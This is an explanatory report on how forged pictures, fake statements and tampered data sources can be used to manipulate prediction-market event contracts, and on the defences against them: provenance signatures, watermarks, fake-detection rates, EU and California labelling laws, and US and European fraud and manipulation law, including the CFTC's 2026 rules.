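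Suspicious timing is often the first clue. In *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation*, Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov (2026) note that the bet on Nicolás Maduro's removal came only hours before his capture. To catch someone trading on a false report, a platform would also need to know when the report first appeared and look for accounts that bought just before. An early purchase could still be luck, or a response to an earlier post that investigators missed.

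### Halts, frozen winnings and agreements

Halting trading while a report is unverified stops a manipulator from selling at the inflated price, but it doesn't stop someone who plans to hold the contracts until they resolve incorrectly. How long a halt should last depends on how quickly other evidence arrives, so it would have to be longer for a besieged town than for a capital city.

Repeated rumours could also keep a contract halted, a problem that has been less common in share markets. A contract on a war may attract alarming rumours every day, and anyone who wanted to keep it closed could spread more. Neither Kalshi's June announcement nor Polymarket's integrity pages mention halting trading because of an unverified report. Kalshi can already halt a contract after a suspected death, but that power covers only one kind of news.

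Platforms can reduce the expected profit from false evidence by freezing winnings. In the one-source example, a platform that detects 55% of successful fakes and withholds the money reduces the expected payout to $1,800, which is what the contracts cost. The freeze has to come before payout. Users of Polymarket's offshore venue, for example, control their own funds, so banning a wallet afterward leaves the winnings with its owner. Freezing on suspicion alone would also punish honest winners, so a platform would need a time limit and a published standard of evidence.

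An agreement with a source's publisher could deal with several of these problems. The publisher could mark which version is final, keep a record of edits and warn the platform about an error before payout. The nearest example is Polymarket's exclusive partnership with Major League Baseball in March 2026, which required Polymarket to put integrity controls in its US rulebook, according to *Polymarket Bans Insider Trading*. ISW's objection to betting suggests that publishers of war maps may refuse such a deal, and a platform that respected a refusal would have to find another source or drop the contract. A publisher that accepted payment would have a financial interest in the contracts it helped to settle.

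### What the published rules cover

Kalshi and Polymarket both tightened their rules on 23 March 2026, and Kalshi added its risk scores in June. Their current rules and controls differ most in how much the platform knows about its traders:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket's offshore venue | Polymarket's US exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from traders | Identity, plus employment for higher-risk contracts | Email address or wallet, plus more from the largest traders | Customer checks as a CFTC-regulated exchange |
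| Who may not trade | Source employees, people with access to inside information, anyone who can influence the event | People using information in breach of a duty, people acting on illegal tips, anyone who can influence the event | Broadly the same as offshore |
| Surveillance | Own staff and Nasdaq software | Own staff and software, with outside firms such as Chainalysis and Palantir | National Futures Association, an industry regulator |
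| Penalties | Exchange discipline, referral to law enforcement | Wallet restrictions, legal action, referral | Suspension, fines, loss of trading rights, referral |

All three venues also prohibit manipulation in general terms, which should cover a forger, but they focus mostly on insiders. The law firm Venable's review, *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026), reports that the exchanges were preparing for expected legislation, particularly on insider trading and conflicts of interest. Polymarket's *Our Commitment* gives ten scenarios, including a coach who knows about an injury and a trader who commissions a private poll. None involves a fake poll, a forged statement or a heated thermometer.

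The platforms' enforcement figures have the same emphasis. For the first quarter of 2026, Kalshi reported more than 150 investigations, over 100 potential insider trades blocked, more than 20 referrals to law enforcement and five disciplinary actions. Polymarket reports more than 100 referrals in total. These include referrals over the soldier in the Maduro case and possible insider bets on US military action in Iran, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Puts Surveillance Controls on Display before US Midterms*.

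These numbers show that the platforms are taking action, but not how much misconduct they miss. A blocked trade may have been legitimate, and a referral may produce no result. A better test would be for outsiders to plant harmless, simulated cases in the surveillance data and count how many the staff find.

Polymarket mostly acted late when evidence was false or disputed. It banned accounts after the threats against Fabian and changed the Paris weather station after the suspicious payouts. The bitcoin pushes were visible on its public ledger from February, but Polymarket did not announce the averaged price until 30 July, after Dai, Jia and Yu posted their first findings on 30 June and Bloomberg reported them on 15 July.

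## How can news outlets, officials and social networks prove what is authentic?

A platform can wait for better evidence before it pays out, but someone else usually has to supply that evidence. News outlets and officials can make their genuine pictures and statements easy to check. One tool for media files is a provenance record, which is signed data, attached to a file, about where the file came from and how it was edited.

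The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the best-known standard for these records, which it calls Content Credentials. The coalition's backers include news organisations, AI developers and social media platforms, according to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026).

### From the camera to the reader

Suppose a photojournalist takes a picture of a damaged building with a camera that supports the standard. C2PA describes a process that would go roughly like this:

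1. The camera writes statements about the picture, such as the time, the place and the device. It also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the image data.
2. The camera signs the statements and the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.
3. A photo editor crops the picture in a program that also supports the standard. The program logs the crop, calculates a new hash and signs a new record, which includes the camera's record.
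4. A reader's app checks the latest signature, recalculates the hash and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones. If someone has changed the picture since the last signature, the hashes will not match.

A common type of hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷, so an altered picture has practically no chance of matching by accident.

The signer is normally a device or program, not a person. The core standard doesn't cover the photographer's identity, although an extension lets people add their names. Anyone can sign a file, so a newsroom has to know which signer to expect. A record signed by an unknown company is little evidence that a picture came from a news agency.

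The edit log can also have gaps. If someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the crop isn't logged. When a supporting program next signs the file, its signature covers the cropped picture, but the log still has no record of the crop. Because the finished file rarely contains the original picture, readers usually can't compare the two. They have to trust the editing program's note that the camera's record was valid when the program opened the file.

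*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) identifies another weakness in the C2PA standard, which lets a signer leave part of a file outside the hash. A checker won't detect changes to that part. The paper argues that a stronger system would detect any change, including changes to ordinary metadata outside the C2PA record. If someone altered the date on a real photograph, it could appear to show that an event happened before a contract's deadline when it happened after, or the reverse.

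### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the signed information has not changed. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* overstates this by saying the signature also assures people that the information is accurate. C2PA warns that provenance alone can't show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". But it also describes a badge that labels a file "authentic and intact", and many readers will take "authentic" to mean that the event happened.

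Signed records would probably not have exposed the false Myrnohrad map or the heated thermometer's readings, because the publishers' own systems would have signed both. A camera can also sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake explosion, and the record would still give the correct time and place of the photograph.

Provenance records are also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the original's record, and some social networks remove the record when a user uploads a picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that someone can paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture that has no record.

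C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust any picture without a record. It is right to be cautious, because most honest witnesses do not yet have a device that signs pictures. In a besieged town, a rule that accepted only signed photographs would exclude most of the real evidence and favour traders who hold "No" contracts.

Records are more useful when a publisher and its audience agree in advance to use them. If Vinci had signed all its press releases, Bloomberg's journalists could have noticed that the forged one had no valid signature. Photo agencies could have made it harder for SalamPix's generated pictures to reach European newsrooms by requiring original camera records from their suppliers. Neither measure would stop a dishonest insider who can use the real signing key.

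### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that an AI generator puts into the pixels of an image or the sound of a recording. People can't see or hear it, but suitable software can detect it. It can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture rather than attached to it.

Watermark detection is statistical, unlike a signature check, which gives an exact answer. In a simplified example, a generator sets 1,000 tiny features of a picture to one of two values, following a secret pattern. An unmarked picture would match about 500 of them by chance and would almost never match 600. If compression damages the watermark but 700 features still match, the watermark is almost certainly there. If heavier editing reduces the matches to 550, the result is less clear because roughly one unmarked picture in a thousand would match at least that many by chance. A social network that checked a million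 unmarked pictures at that threshold would wrongly flag about a thousand.

A watermark also holds less information than a signed record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) therefore recommends combining them, with the watermark linking to a fuller record stored online. If a screenshot removes the attached record, software can use the watermark to find the stored copy.

The absence of a watermark proves very little, because the picture may be a real photograph or may come from a generator that doesn't add watermarks, the kind a careful forger would prefer. The presence of a watermark is much better evidence that AI was involved, but it does not prove that the event is invented. A real photograph that someone sharpened with an AI tool might have the same watermark as a wholly generated scene.

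### How well can people and software spot fakes?

When a picture has no record or watermark, people have to judge it by its content. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 165 people sorted difficult pictures into real photographs and images made with the generator Midjourney. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

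Other tests produced very different results. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a large web experiment that began in August 2025 and used portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), 1,667 people judged 20 portraits each and did fairly well. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested people on everyday scenes and "special" scenarios, and included pictures degraded by online sharing or copying. The table's last column gives the false-alarm rate, the share of real pictures that people wrongly called fake.

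| Test | Generated pictures spotted | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 84.7% | 14.3% |
| Everyday scenes | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| Special scenarios | 39.6% | 20.6% |

In the special scenarios, about 60% of the generated pictures passed as real. These results are probably a better guide to news pictures than the portrait test, because a contract on a missile strike will rarely depend on a clear picture of one face. In the portrait test, people who felt surer of their judgement were only somewhat more accurate.

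Practice helps people tell generated images from real ones. In *Bridging the Gap*, people who had seen some examples spotted 55.9% of generated pictures, up from 42.1%, and also became slightly better at recognising real ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that a 30-minute lesson made US government analysts better at the same task. The lesson, given in 2024, pointed out patterns in 50 generated pictures and seven real ones, but newer generators may no longer leave the same patterns.

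Software is improving too. The *Frontier vision-language models* study found that the best general-purpose AI models now beat young adults at the portrait task. But the models' confidence matched their accuracy less well, which is a serious drawback for anyone deciding how much to trust an answer.

Good evidence on audio and video is scarcer. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic evidence in court, cites a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance at telling real images, audio and text from synthetic ones. For video, the dispute over Benjamin Netanyahu's café footage, which Grok labelled AI-generated, is a reason for caution.

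### Why a detector cannot settle a payout

Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real pictures, which is much better than people did in any of those tests. If traders submit 1,000 pictures as evidence and 20 are fake, the detector flags 19 of the fakes. It also flags 49 of the 980 real pictures, so 72% of the 68 flagged pictures are real.

If 500 of the 1,000 pictures were fake, 95% of the flagged ones would be fake. A warning from the same detector can therefore mean that a picture is probably real or almost certainly fake, depending on how common fakes are. Nobody knows what share of the pictures in disputes over event contracts are fake, but it will be higher when a lot of money depends on a single picture.

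Using two detectors helps if their mistakes are independent. In the first example, the pictures flagged by both would include about 18 fakes and only two or three real ones. But detectors trained on similar pictures may make the same mistakes, as the AI models that Kota tested on Kalshi questions did. A forger may also be able to try several fakes on a public detector and submit one that passes, so a detector that catches 95% of ordinary fakes could be much less likely to catch one chosen this way.

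Even a perfect detector could show only whether a picture is genuine, while the contract depends on whether something happened. A town may have fallen even though the most popular picture of its capture is fake. Detectors are useful for choosing which pictures to examine more closely, but the people examining them need other evidence.

### Checks that don't depend on the file

A newsroom can confirm a surprising statement through a second channel that the sender did not supply. If an email announces a minister's resignation, a reporter can call a press office number that the newsroom already had. Officials can make this easier by publishing important statements on both a website and a social media account, each run by different staff with different passwords. A forger would then have to break into both, and anyone who found the statement in only one place would have a reason to wait.

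Official accounts also need better protection than a password and a phone number. In 2024, attackers hijacked the SEC's account by taking over a phone number, which let them receive codes sent to it by text message. A physical security key, a small device needed to log in, would block that method if the agency also stopped allowing password resets by phone. Requiring two people to approve any post that could move a market would help against a stolen login, but only if the account's software enforces the rule.

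Two-person approval is less suitable for denials, because they have to be fast. In 2023 the Arlington fire department publicly denied the Pentagon rumour 17 minutes after the first call about it. It could have posted much sooner that it had no report of an explosion and was checking. An agency can write such a message in advance and let the duty officer post it alone. The message should say only what the agency knows, because a confident denial that proved wrong would mislead traders just as a hoax does and make people doubt the next denial.

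Maps and databases need protection from insiders. A publisher can require a second editor to approve each change to a front line, and keep a public log of when each change was made and what evidence supported it. Under these rules, whoever drew the false advance on the Myrnohrad map would have needed an accomplice or a careless colleague to approve it. If they had published it without approval, traders could have seen that in the log. ISW's notes about whether the day's map is final are a useful step, but they don't explain individual changes.

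A public log should identify editors by code instead of by name, because bettors may threaten an editor whose decision they need to change, as the threats against Emanuel Fabian show. Some evidence about front lines will have to stay private to protect soldiers and witnesses, but outsiders could still see that a second person had reviewed it.

Reporters can check where and when a picture or video was taken. They compare buildings, signs and hills with maps and older images, and search for earlier copies. They can also ask the source for the original file and look for other shots of the same scene, such as the café's own pictures of Netanyahu's visit.

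Shadows can sometimes rule out a claimed date. In mid-November, the midday sun over Myrnohrad reaches only about 23.3 degrees above the horizon, so an upright post on level ground casts a shadow at least 2.3 times its height (1/tan 23.3°). If a picture shows such posts with shadows equal to their height, the sun was at 45 degrees, and the picture can't have been taken there in mid-November. Matching shadows don't prove that a picture is authentic, since a fake can have the right shadows by luck or by design.

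### Badges, labels and notes

Social networks have three main ways to help users judge a post, and all of them work better against some fakes than others.

Verification badges are supposed to show who runs an account, but Twitter's paid blue ticks did not do so reliably, as the Bloomberg Feed impostor showed. A badge based on identity checks would make impersonation harder, but it would not help when a real account is hijacked, as the SEC's was.

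Social networks can label AI-generated pictures, and the label can appear before traders see the post if the network checks for a signed record or watermark when someone uploads the file. But a label describes how a picture or recording was made, not whether its message is genuine, as Netanyahu's Farsi video showed. Labels may also make unlabelled fakes more believable, if users assume that the network would have labelled any fake.

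On X, users can correct a claim by proposing a Community Note, which appears publicly only after people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but collecting the ratings usually takes hours, and many proposed notes never appear.

That is far too slow to protect prices, since the dip after the Pentagon rumour was over within minutes. A note could do more to prevent a false resolution, especially when a dispute goes to a token vote that lasts for days. It might also have helped with the fake Los Angeles poll, which wasn't exposed for about four days. But traders could try to write or rate notes to suit their bets, so a platform should treat a note as a lead to check, not as proof.

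### Labelling laws in the EU and California

The EU and California now require AI developers to mark the media their systems produce. The EU's duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. Two laws amended it on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) covers one of them, SB 1000, and GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) gives the text of the other.

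| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks in generated media | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market | Since 2 August 2026, extended to smaller developers on 30 September |
| Visible labels | Professional users must label deepfakes | No duty on the person who makes the media |
| Social networks | No duty under Article 50, but encouraged to preserve marks | From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect and display provenance data |
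| Cameras | No duty under Article 50 | Duties begin in 2028 |
| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

The last California figure comes from TechInformed. The EU limit is lower for small companies, which face the smaller of the two amounts.

California's hidden mark must identify the developer, the AI system and the time of creation, and must state whether the system created the content or only altered it. Developers also have to offer a free tool that reads the mark. SB 1000 dropped an earlier requirement to offer users a visible label. From January, platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to show people whether a file has provenance data, and must not knowingly remove that data where keeping it is technically feasible. The platform rules should make provenance data much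 more useful, but they can't restore data already lost when a user took a screenshot.

The EU's definition of a deepfake is broad enough to include a realistic picture of a missile strike or a captured town, whether or not the maker meant to deceive anyone. Professional users must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

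A voluntary code gives companies one way to show that they comply with the law. The code includes signed metadata and watermarks that are hard to remove, according to the law firm PLMJ. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed it, according to the European Commission's list (2026). They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, but not Midjourney, xAI or the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. The law applies to companies whether or not they sign.

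Both laws have gaps that matter for event contracts. The EU labelling duty exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, and the Commission's example is deepfakes that individuals share on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional. A trader who makes one fake for one bet might therefore claim the exemption, but someone who does it every week probably could not.

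California does not require a mark for a "minor modification", which includes sharpening, according to the bill text on CalMatters (2026). The developer of an AI tool that sharpened a picture of a missile fragment might therefore argue that no mark was necessary, even if the tool had invented a decisive detail. The Commission's guidelines handle such edits better, because their test is whether an edit changes how people judge the picture's authenticity.

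A forger is unlikely to obey a labelling law, so most of the benefit will come from marks that generators add automatically. These marks will help identify fakes made by careless users or shared by people who don't know they are fake. They won't help with fakes from generators that ignore the rules. Neither law requires a label on a false sentence that a person typed, such as the Walter Bloomberg post about the Pentagon.

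## What can regulators and prosecutors do, and where do their powers stop?

Fraud and manipulation laws apply to a lie whether a person typed it or an AI system generated it, unlike labelling laws, which deal with how someone made a picture. In the United States, fraud and manipulation laws cover most traders who profit from a fake, but they are much weaker against hoaxers who never trade and against people abroad whom investigators can't identify.

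### What a US case has to prove

The main federal statute is the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and swaps. The CFTC enforces it through civil cases, and the Justice Department through criminal ones. The CFTC's June proposal on event contracts, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), quotes a definition under which a swap can be a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A contract on a ceasefire or an inflation figure easily fits that definition, but one on whether Volodymyr Zelensky will wear a suit may not.

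The CFTC's Rule 180.1 bans fraudulent schemes and false or misleading statements of important facts in connection with a swap or future. The agency has to prove that the accused acted intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means ignoring an obvious danger that the statement was false. The agency doesn't have to prove that the price moved, because the rule also covers attempts.

The Act separately bans false reports about market conditions that tend to affect a commodity's price. Knowingly sending one is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The ban is hard to apply to event contracts because a false report about the wheat harvest affects the price of wheat, but a missile strike has no price apart from the contract on it. Prosecutors would probably find the fraud rule easier to use.

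Price manipulation is harder to prove than fraud. The CFTC has to show that the accused could influence the price, that the price became artificial, that the accused caused this, and that they specifically intended it. For attempted manipulation, it has to show only the intent and some act to carry it out.

Wire fraud is a general federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years in most cases. It requires an intent to defraud, the use of electronic communications across state or national borders, and a scheme to obtain money or property through an important falsehood. Prosecutors can use it even if a court decides that an event contract isn't a swap.

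Securities fraud law applies when the lie concerns shares or other securities. The CFTC modelled Rule 180.1 on the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, so the two require similar proof. Some event contracts may fall under both agencies. A contract on one company's bankruptcy, such as the one on Beyond Meat, might count as a "security-based swap", which the SEC regulates.

| Law | Falsehood | State of mind | Connection to a trade |
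|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 180.1 | Important false statement or deceptive scheme | Intent or recklessness | Some connection to a swap or future, though the accused need not have traded |
| False-report crime | False report about market conditions | Knowledge | The report tends to affect a commodity's price |
| Price manipulation | Not essential | Specific intent to create an artificial price | The accused caused an artificial price, unless the charge is an attempt |
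| Wire fraud | Important falsehood | Intent to defraud | None, but the aim must be money or property |
| Securities fraud | Important false statement or deceptive scheme | Intent or recklessness in civil cases | Some connection to the purchase or sale of a security |

In February 2026 the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan called event-contract markets "an area that I am looking at", according to Paul Weiss' *CFTC Chairman Outlines Regulatory Agenda for Prediction Markets and Cryptocurrency*.

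### A trader, a hoaxer and a forger

Suppose a trader on a registered US exchange buys Yes contracts at 9 cents, posts a generated picture of a missile strike and sells at 25 cents. This is the easiest of the three cases. The trader made a false statement to take other traders' money, so both Rule 180.1 and the wire fraud statute apply. Most of the argument in court would be about what the trader knew. Finding the picture in the trader's account with an image generator would largely settle that question. If the trader found the picture online, had doubts and posted it anyway, the CFTC might still prove recklessness, but a wire fraud charge would probably fail without proof of an intent to deceive. A real strike the next day would not be a defence, because the report was false when the trader posted it.

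A hoaxer who posts the same picture but holds no contracts might still be liable. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that a securities fraud only has to coincide with a trade by somebody, so James Craig, who posted the fake Muddy Waters tweets, was wrong to imply that a hoaxer could be liable for securities fraud only after making a profit. The CFTC has said that securities cases will guide its use of Rule 180.1.

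The hoax must still be connected to trading. A hoaxer creates that connection by sending the picture to market-news accounts or naming the contract in the post. Posting it to frighten a city's residents may not be enough, even if traders lose money as a result. Wire fraud is a poor fit too, because the Supreme Court held in *Kelly v. United States* (2020) that taking property must be an aim of the scheme and not only a by-product.

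Other criminal laws fill part of this gap. One federal law punishes hoaxes about bombings, terrorism and similar attacks with up to five years in prison, and might have covered the false Pentagon report. Another covers people who pretend to be federal officials and act in that role. Neither law covers a fake opinion poll from someone with no position in the market, so a market case would depend on proving that the author meant to influence traders.

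The forger in the last case holds Yes contracts on an event that didn't happen and submits a fake government letter while the result is in dispute. On Kalshi, the staff who read the letter also control the payout, so this is a fairly ordinary fraud. On Polymarket's offshore venue, the forger would deceive UMA's token holders, but the money would come from traders holding No. Federal courts have disagreed about whether wire fraud requires the person deceived to also be the one who loses property. Rule 180.1 avoids that problem because it covers deceit "upon any person" in connection with a swap.

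The CFTC could also argue that a false settlement value is an artificial price. It made a related argument in cases against banks that submitted false figures for Libor, an interest-rate benchmark, to improve their trading results. A forger whose letter fools nobody could still face a charge of attempted manipulation.

A large token holder who votes for the wrong answer without forging anything is harder to charge. A vote is not a false statement of fact, and the voter can say they read the contract's rules differently. Prosecutors would need evidence of something more, such as a bribe or a secret agreement to split the winnings.

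### What an exchange may list

All these laws apply after somebody has lied. The Commodity Exchange Act also has a preventive rule, which requires registered exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". An exchange can usually certify that a new contract complies and list it without waiting for approval, so the CFTC depends on accurate notices from the exchanges. In November 2026 the agency was examining whether Kalshi had properly notified it of some proposed contracts, according to EconoTimes. Kalshi said that those submissions concerned the weather.

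In 2010, Congress also gave the CFTC the power to block an event contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if the agency finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The CFTC's 2011 rule banned contracts in those categories without defining the categories or requiring the statute's public-interest analysis. The law firm Cahill (2026) notes that nearly every attempt to apply the rule led to a dispute.

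The CFTC replaced that approach in 2026, a year in which it also changed several other rules:

| Date | Action | Status or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Withdrew a 2024 proposal to ban whole categories of contract | Complete |
| March | Issued an advisory that covered susceptibility to manipulation, and asked for public comments | Comments closed 30 April |
| 10 June | Proposed a new public-interest test | Comments closed 27 July |
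| September | Warned exchanges about contracts on what a person will say or do | Exchanges must address the risks before listing |
| October | Proposed adding event contracts to its definition of a swap | Proposal |
| 23 November | Adopted reporting rules for event contracts | Apply from 29 January 2027 |
| 3 December | Proposed limits on advertising and promotion | Proposal |
| 4 December | Adopted the public-interest test | Takes effect 60 days after official publication |

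The February withdrawal partly reflected a change of philosophy. Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Withdraws Proposal Banning Prediction Market Sports Betting* (2026) reported that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, called the 2024 proposal a "frolic into merit regulation". He meant that the agency had been judging whether contracts were worthwhile. Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* describes the March steps as part of an effort to make the rules clearer.

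The September warning is the most relevant to cloned voices. It concerned contracts on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. The speaker can decide the first kind of contract by saying one word. A forger might be able to do the same with a few seconds of convincing audio if the exchange relied on a clip without checking its source.

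The October proposal could strengthen fraud cases over unusual contracts, including the one on Zelensky's suit. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* that the CFTC excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap while proposing to include event contracts. According to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*, the agency also wants to confirm that it has "exclusive jurisdiction" and that states can't regulate these markets. But courts will make the final decision, and since 2024 federal judges have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If they decide that some event contracts aren't swaps, Rule 180.1 may not cover lies about those contracts, though the wire fraud statute still would.

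The November rule should help investigators identify traders. Since 2017, exchanges had relied on promises from CFTC staff not to enforce the normal reporting rules for event contracts (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes event-contract reporting rule, ends no-action relief*, 2026). From 29 January, exchanges must report these contracts in much the same way as futures and collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). That should make it harder for one person to hide a large position behind ten accounts on a registered exchange.

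According to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), the proposal of 3 December includes limits on undisclosed promotion by influencers. If the CFTC adopts it, readers may be able to tell when a prediction-market company has paid an account that also posts breaking news, but disclosure would not ensure that the news is true.

### The rule of 4 December

Under the final rule, the CFTC first asks whether a contract involves one of the five listed activities and, if it does, whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. A contract "involves" an activity only if something that happens in that activity determines how the contract settles. The rule must still appear in the Federal Register, so it can't take effect before February 2027.

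The June proposal gives examples of how this test works. A contract on whether Russia will strike Kyiv with a missile involves war, but one on whether oil will close above $120 does not, because an exchange's published price decides the result, even though a war could push that price up. Exchanges can therefore still list contracts whose prices a fake video of a missile strike might move.

An exchange might argue that the Myrnohrad contract depended on a map rather than a war, because a mapmaker's shading is a published measurement, like the oil price. That argument would probably fail, because traders care about the oil price itself, while the red shading mattered only as evidence that Russian troops had taken a crossing.

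Under the proposal's strict reading, a contract on a leader leaving office involves assassination if its terms let an assassination produce a Yes. An exchange could avoid this by listing the departures that count, such as resignation, electoral defeat or natural death. But with that wording, if a leader died suddenly, the payout could depend on whether the death was natural, and a forger might make a great deal of money from a fake medical report.

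For contracts that do involve a listed activity, the final rule requires the CFTC to weigh several factors together. According to EconoTimes, the CFTC must weigh the risk of manipulation, weaknesses in settlement, possible misuse of confidential information and the strain on the exchange's compliance systems against the contract's value for hedging and for revealing useful prices.

In June the agency explained that good settlement terms should be "clear, objective, and publicly verifiable", with a suitable data source and a suitable way of resolving disputes. The colour test in the Myrnohrad contract arguably met the first three of these sensible requirements, but one unauthorised edit still defeated it. To catch that weakness, CFTC staff would have to use the manipulation factor to ask who can alter the source, who checks the changes and how quickly the publisher corrects a mistake.

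Timing is another weakness. The CFTC has to start its review within ten days of a contract's listing and send the exchange its written concerns by day 15. The exchange can respond by day 30, and the CFTC has until day 90 to issue an order, unless the exchange agrees to an extension. If the CFTC issues no order, the contract can stay listed. A contract on whether a missile will hit a city this week would settle before the CFTC had to explain its objections. The process will therefore work best against standard terms that an exchange plans to reuse.

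According to EconoTimes, the CFTC expects to find that contracts that settle directly on war, terrorism or assassination are contrary to the public interest in "the overwhelming majority of cases".

### Thermometers and bets in Europe

Météo-France's complaint about the Paris thermometer alleges tampering with a data processing system, which is a simpler basis for prosecution than market law. Under the French Penal Code, deliberately distorting how such a system works carries up to five years in prison and a fine of €150,000. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone placed a bet, or that a bet on the weather is a financial product.

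If someone warmed the air around a sensor, prosecutors might face the defence that the sensor measured that air correctly and the system worked as designed. In 2017, a Chinese court rejected a similar distinction between altering what a sensor measures and damaging the system itself. It convicted officials of damaging a computer system because they had blocked air-quality monitors with cotton yarn. French courts don't have to follow that decision, but its reasoning is persuasive, because an air-quality monitor or a weather station is supposed to measure conditions in the area, not inside a small space that somebody has altered.

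The EU's Market Abuse Regulation has a broad ban on false information, but it covers only financial instruments that trade on European venues and others whose value depends on them or affects them. EU law's list of financial instruments includes derivatives on securities, currencies, the weather and official economic statistics. It does not mention derivatives on events such as a ceasefire or the fall of a town, although a general category for other derivatives leaves some room to argue that these are covered.

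The Paris contracts resembled weather derivatives, but they traded on Polymarket's offshore venue. Although the thermometer was in France, the regulation probably did not apply unless a regulator could connect the contracts to an instrument on a European market.

A false report can still break European market law by moving the price of something other than an event contract. If a fake picture of a strike on a French factory lowers the owner's share price, the regulation applies to the report, whatever bets its author has made. The regulation also covers people who should have known that the information was false, which is why the French regulator could fine Bloomberg over the Vinci hoax.

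The UK kept a similar market-abuse regime after leaving the EU, so it has the same problem of deciding which contracts are financial instruments. But the Gambling Act 2005 makes cheating at gambling a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. Cheating includes deceiving people about an event or process that others have bet on, or interfering with it. If a court treated an event contract as a bet, the offence would cover the person who heated a thermometer or forged a letter, and prosecutors would not have to prove anything about a market price, or even that the person made a profit.

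### Where investigators get stuck

Using an offshore venue does not by itself put a trader beyond the reach of US law. In April 2026 the CFTC brought insider trading charges against the soldier accused of betting on Nicolás Maduro's capture. The CFTC acknowledged in its June proposal that he had used an unregistered platform. It could still reach him because he was a US service member who had allegedly misused information about a US operation.

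It would be harder to charge a foreign trader who posted a fake about a foreign town and bet on it offshore. The Commodity Exchange Act's rules on swaps apply abroad only if the activity has a "direct and significant" connection with US commerce or is an attempt to evade the rules. Trading by Americans who regularly get around Polymarket's ban might establish that connection, but prosecutors would have to prove it. They would also need another country to hand over the suspect.

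Evidence held abroad raises similar problems. The Institute for the Study of War is in Washington, so a US court can order it to produce records of who edited its map. US investigators would need help from French authorities to get records from a French weather station, and an Iranian photo agency would be unlikely to answer a request for records.

Polymarket's public ledger lets investigators follow money between wallets, often until someone converts it into ordinary currency through a company that checks customers' identities. That identifies the trader, but investigators must also connect that person to the fake, which may have come from a different country, a borrowed phone or an account opened an hour earlier. The CFTC's new identity data will not help them do this for offshore trading, because the reporting rule applies to registered exchanges.

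These investigations can take years, but a payout may take only hours. US prosecutors took three years to charge two alleged members of the group behind the false White House tweet, and French authorities never identified the Vinci forgers. A court can freeze a known suspect's winnings, but only if investigators find the money before the suspect moves it.

Whether penalties deter manipulation depends partly on the chance of being caught. In an earlier example, a manipulator gained $3,200 by selling contracts after a false report. The CFTC can seek up to three times the gain or more than $1 million for each violation, whichever is greater. If a court takes back the $3,200 and adds a penalty of three times that amount, the scheme loses money on average only if the chance of punishment is above 25%. With a penalty of $1 million, a chance of about one in 300 is enough. Courts seldom impose the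 maximum on small offenders, though; Craig, for example, had to pay $217 in his civil case.

The US Constitution's protection of free speech gives dishonest traders and forgers little protection in these cases. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. But under the court's lead opinion, the government can still punish lies told to obtain money.

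A hoaxer who holds no position in the market has a better argument, particularly if the post was satire or a political protest. A clear label such as "AI-generated parody" would also make intent to deceive hard to prove, although someone else who cropped out the label and traded on the picture could be guilty. Journalists have more protection in the US than in France. A US regulator would normally have to show that a newsroom was at least reckless, and an ordinary failure to check a forged press release might not be enough.

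### Should exchanges offer contracts on war?

The CFTC's June proposal sets out most of the case for banning contracts on attacks. The people who know most about a coming attack are usually soldiers or officials who cannot legally trade, so the price may reflect little knowledge. The contracts could encourage leaks, or even violence by someone who stands to profit. The agency also worried that attackers could buy No contracts to make an attack look unlikely and draw attention away from their target. This last concern is speculative, since the tactic would work only if security forces paid attention to the price.

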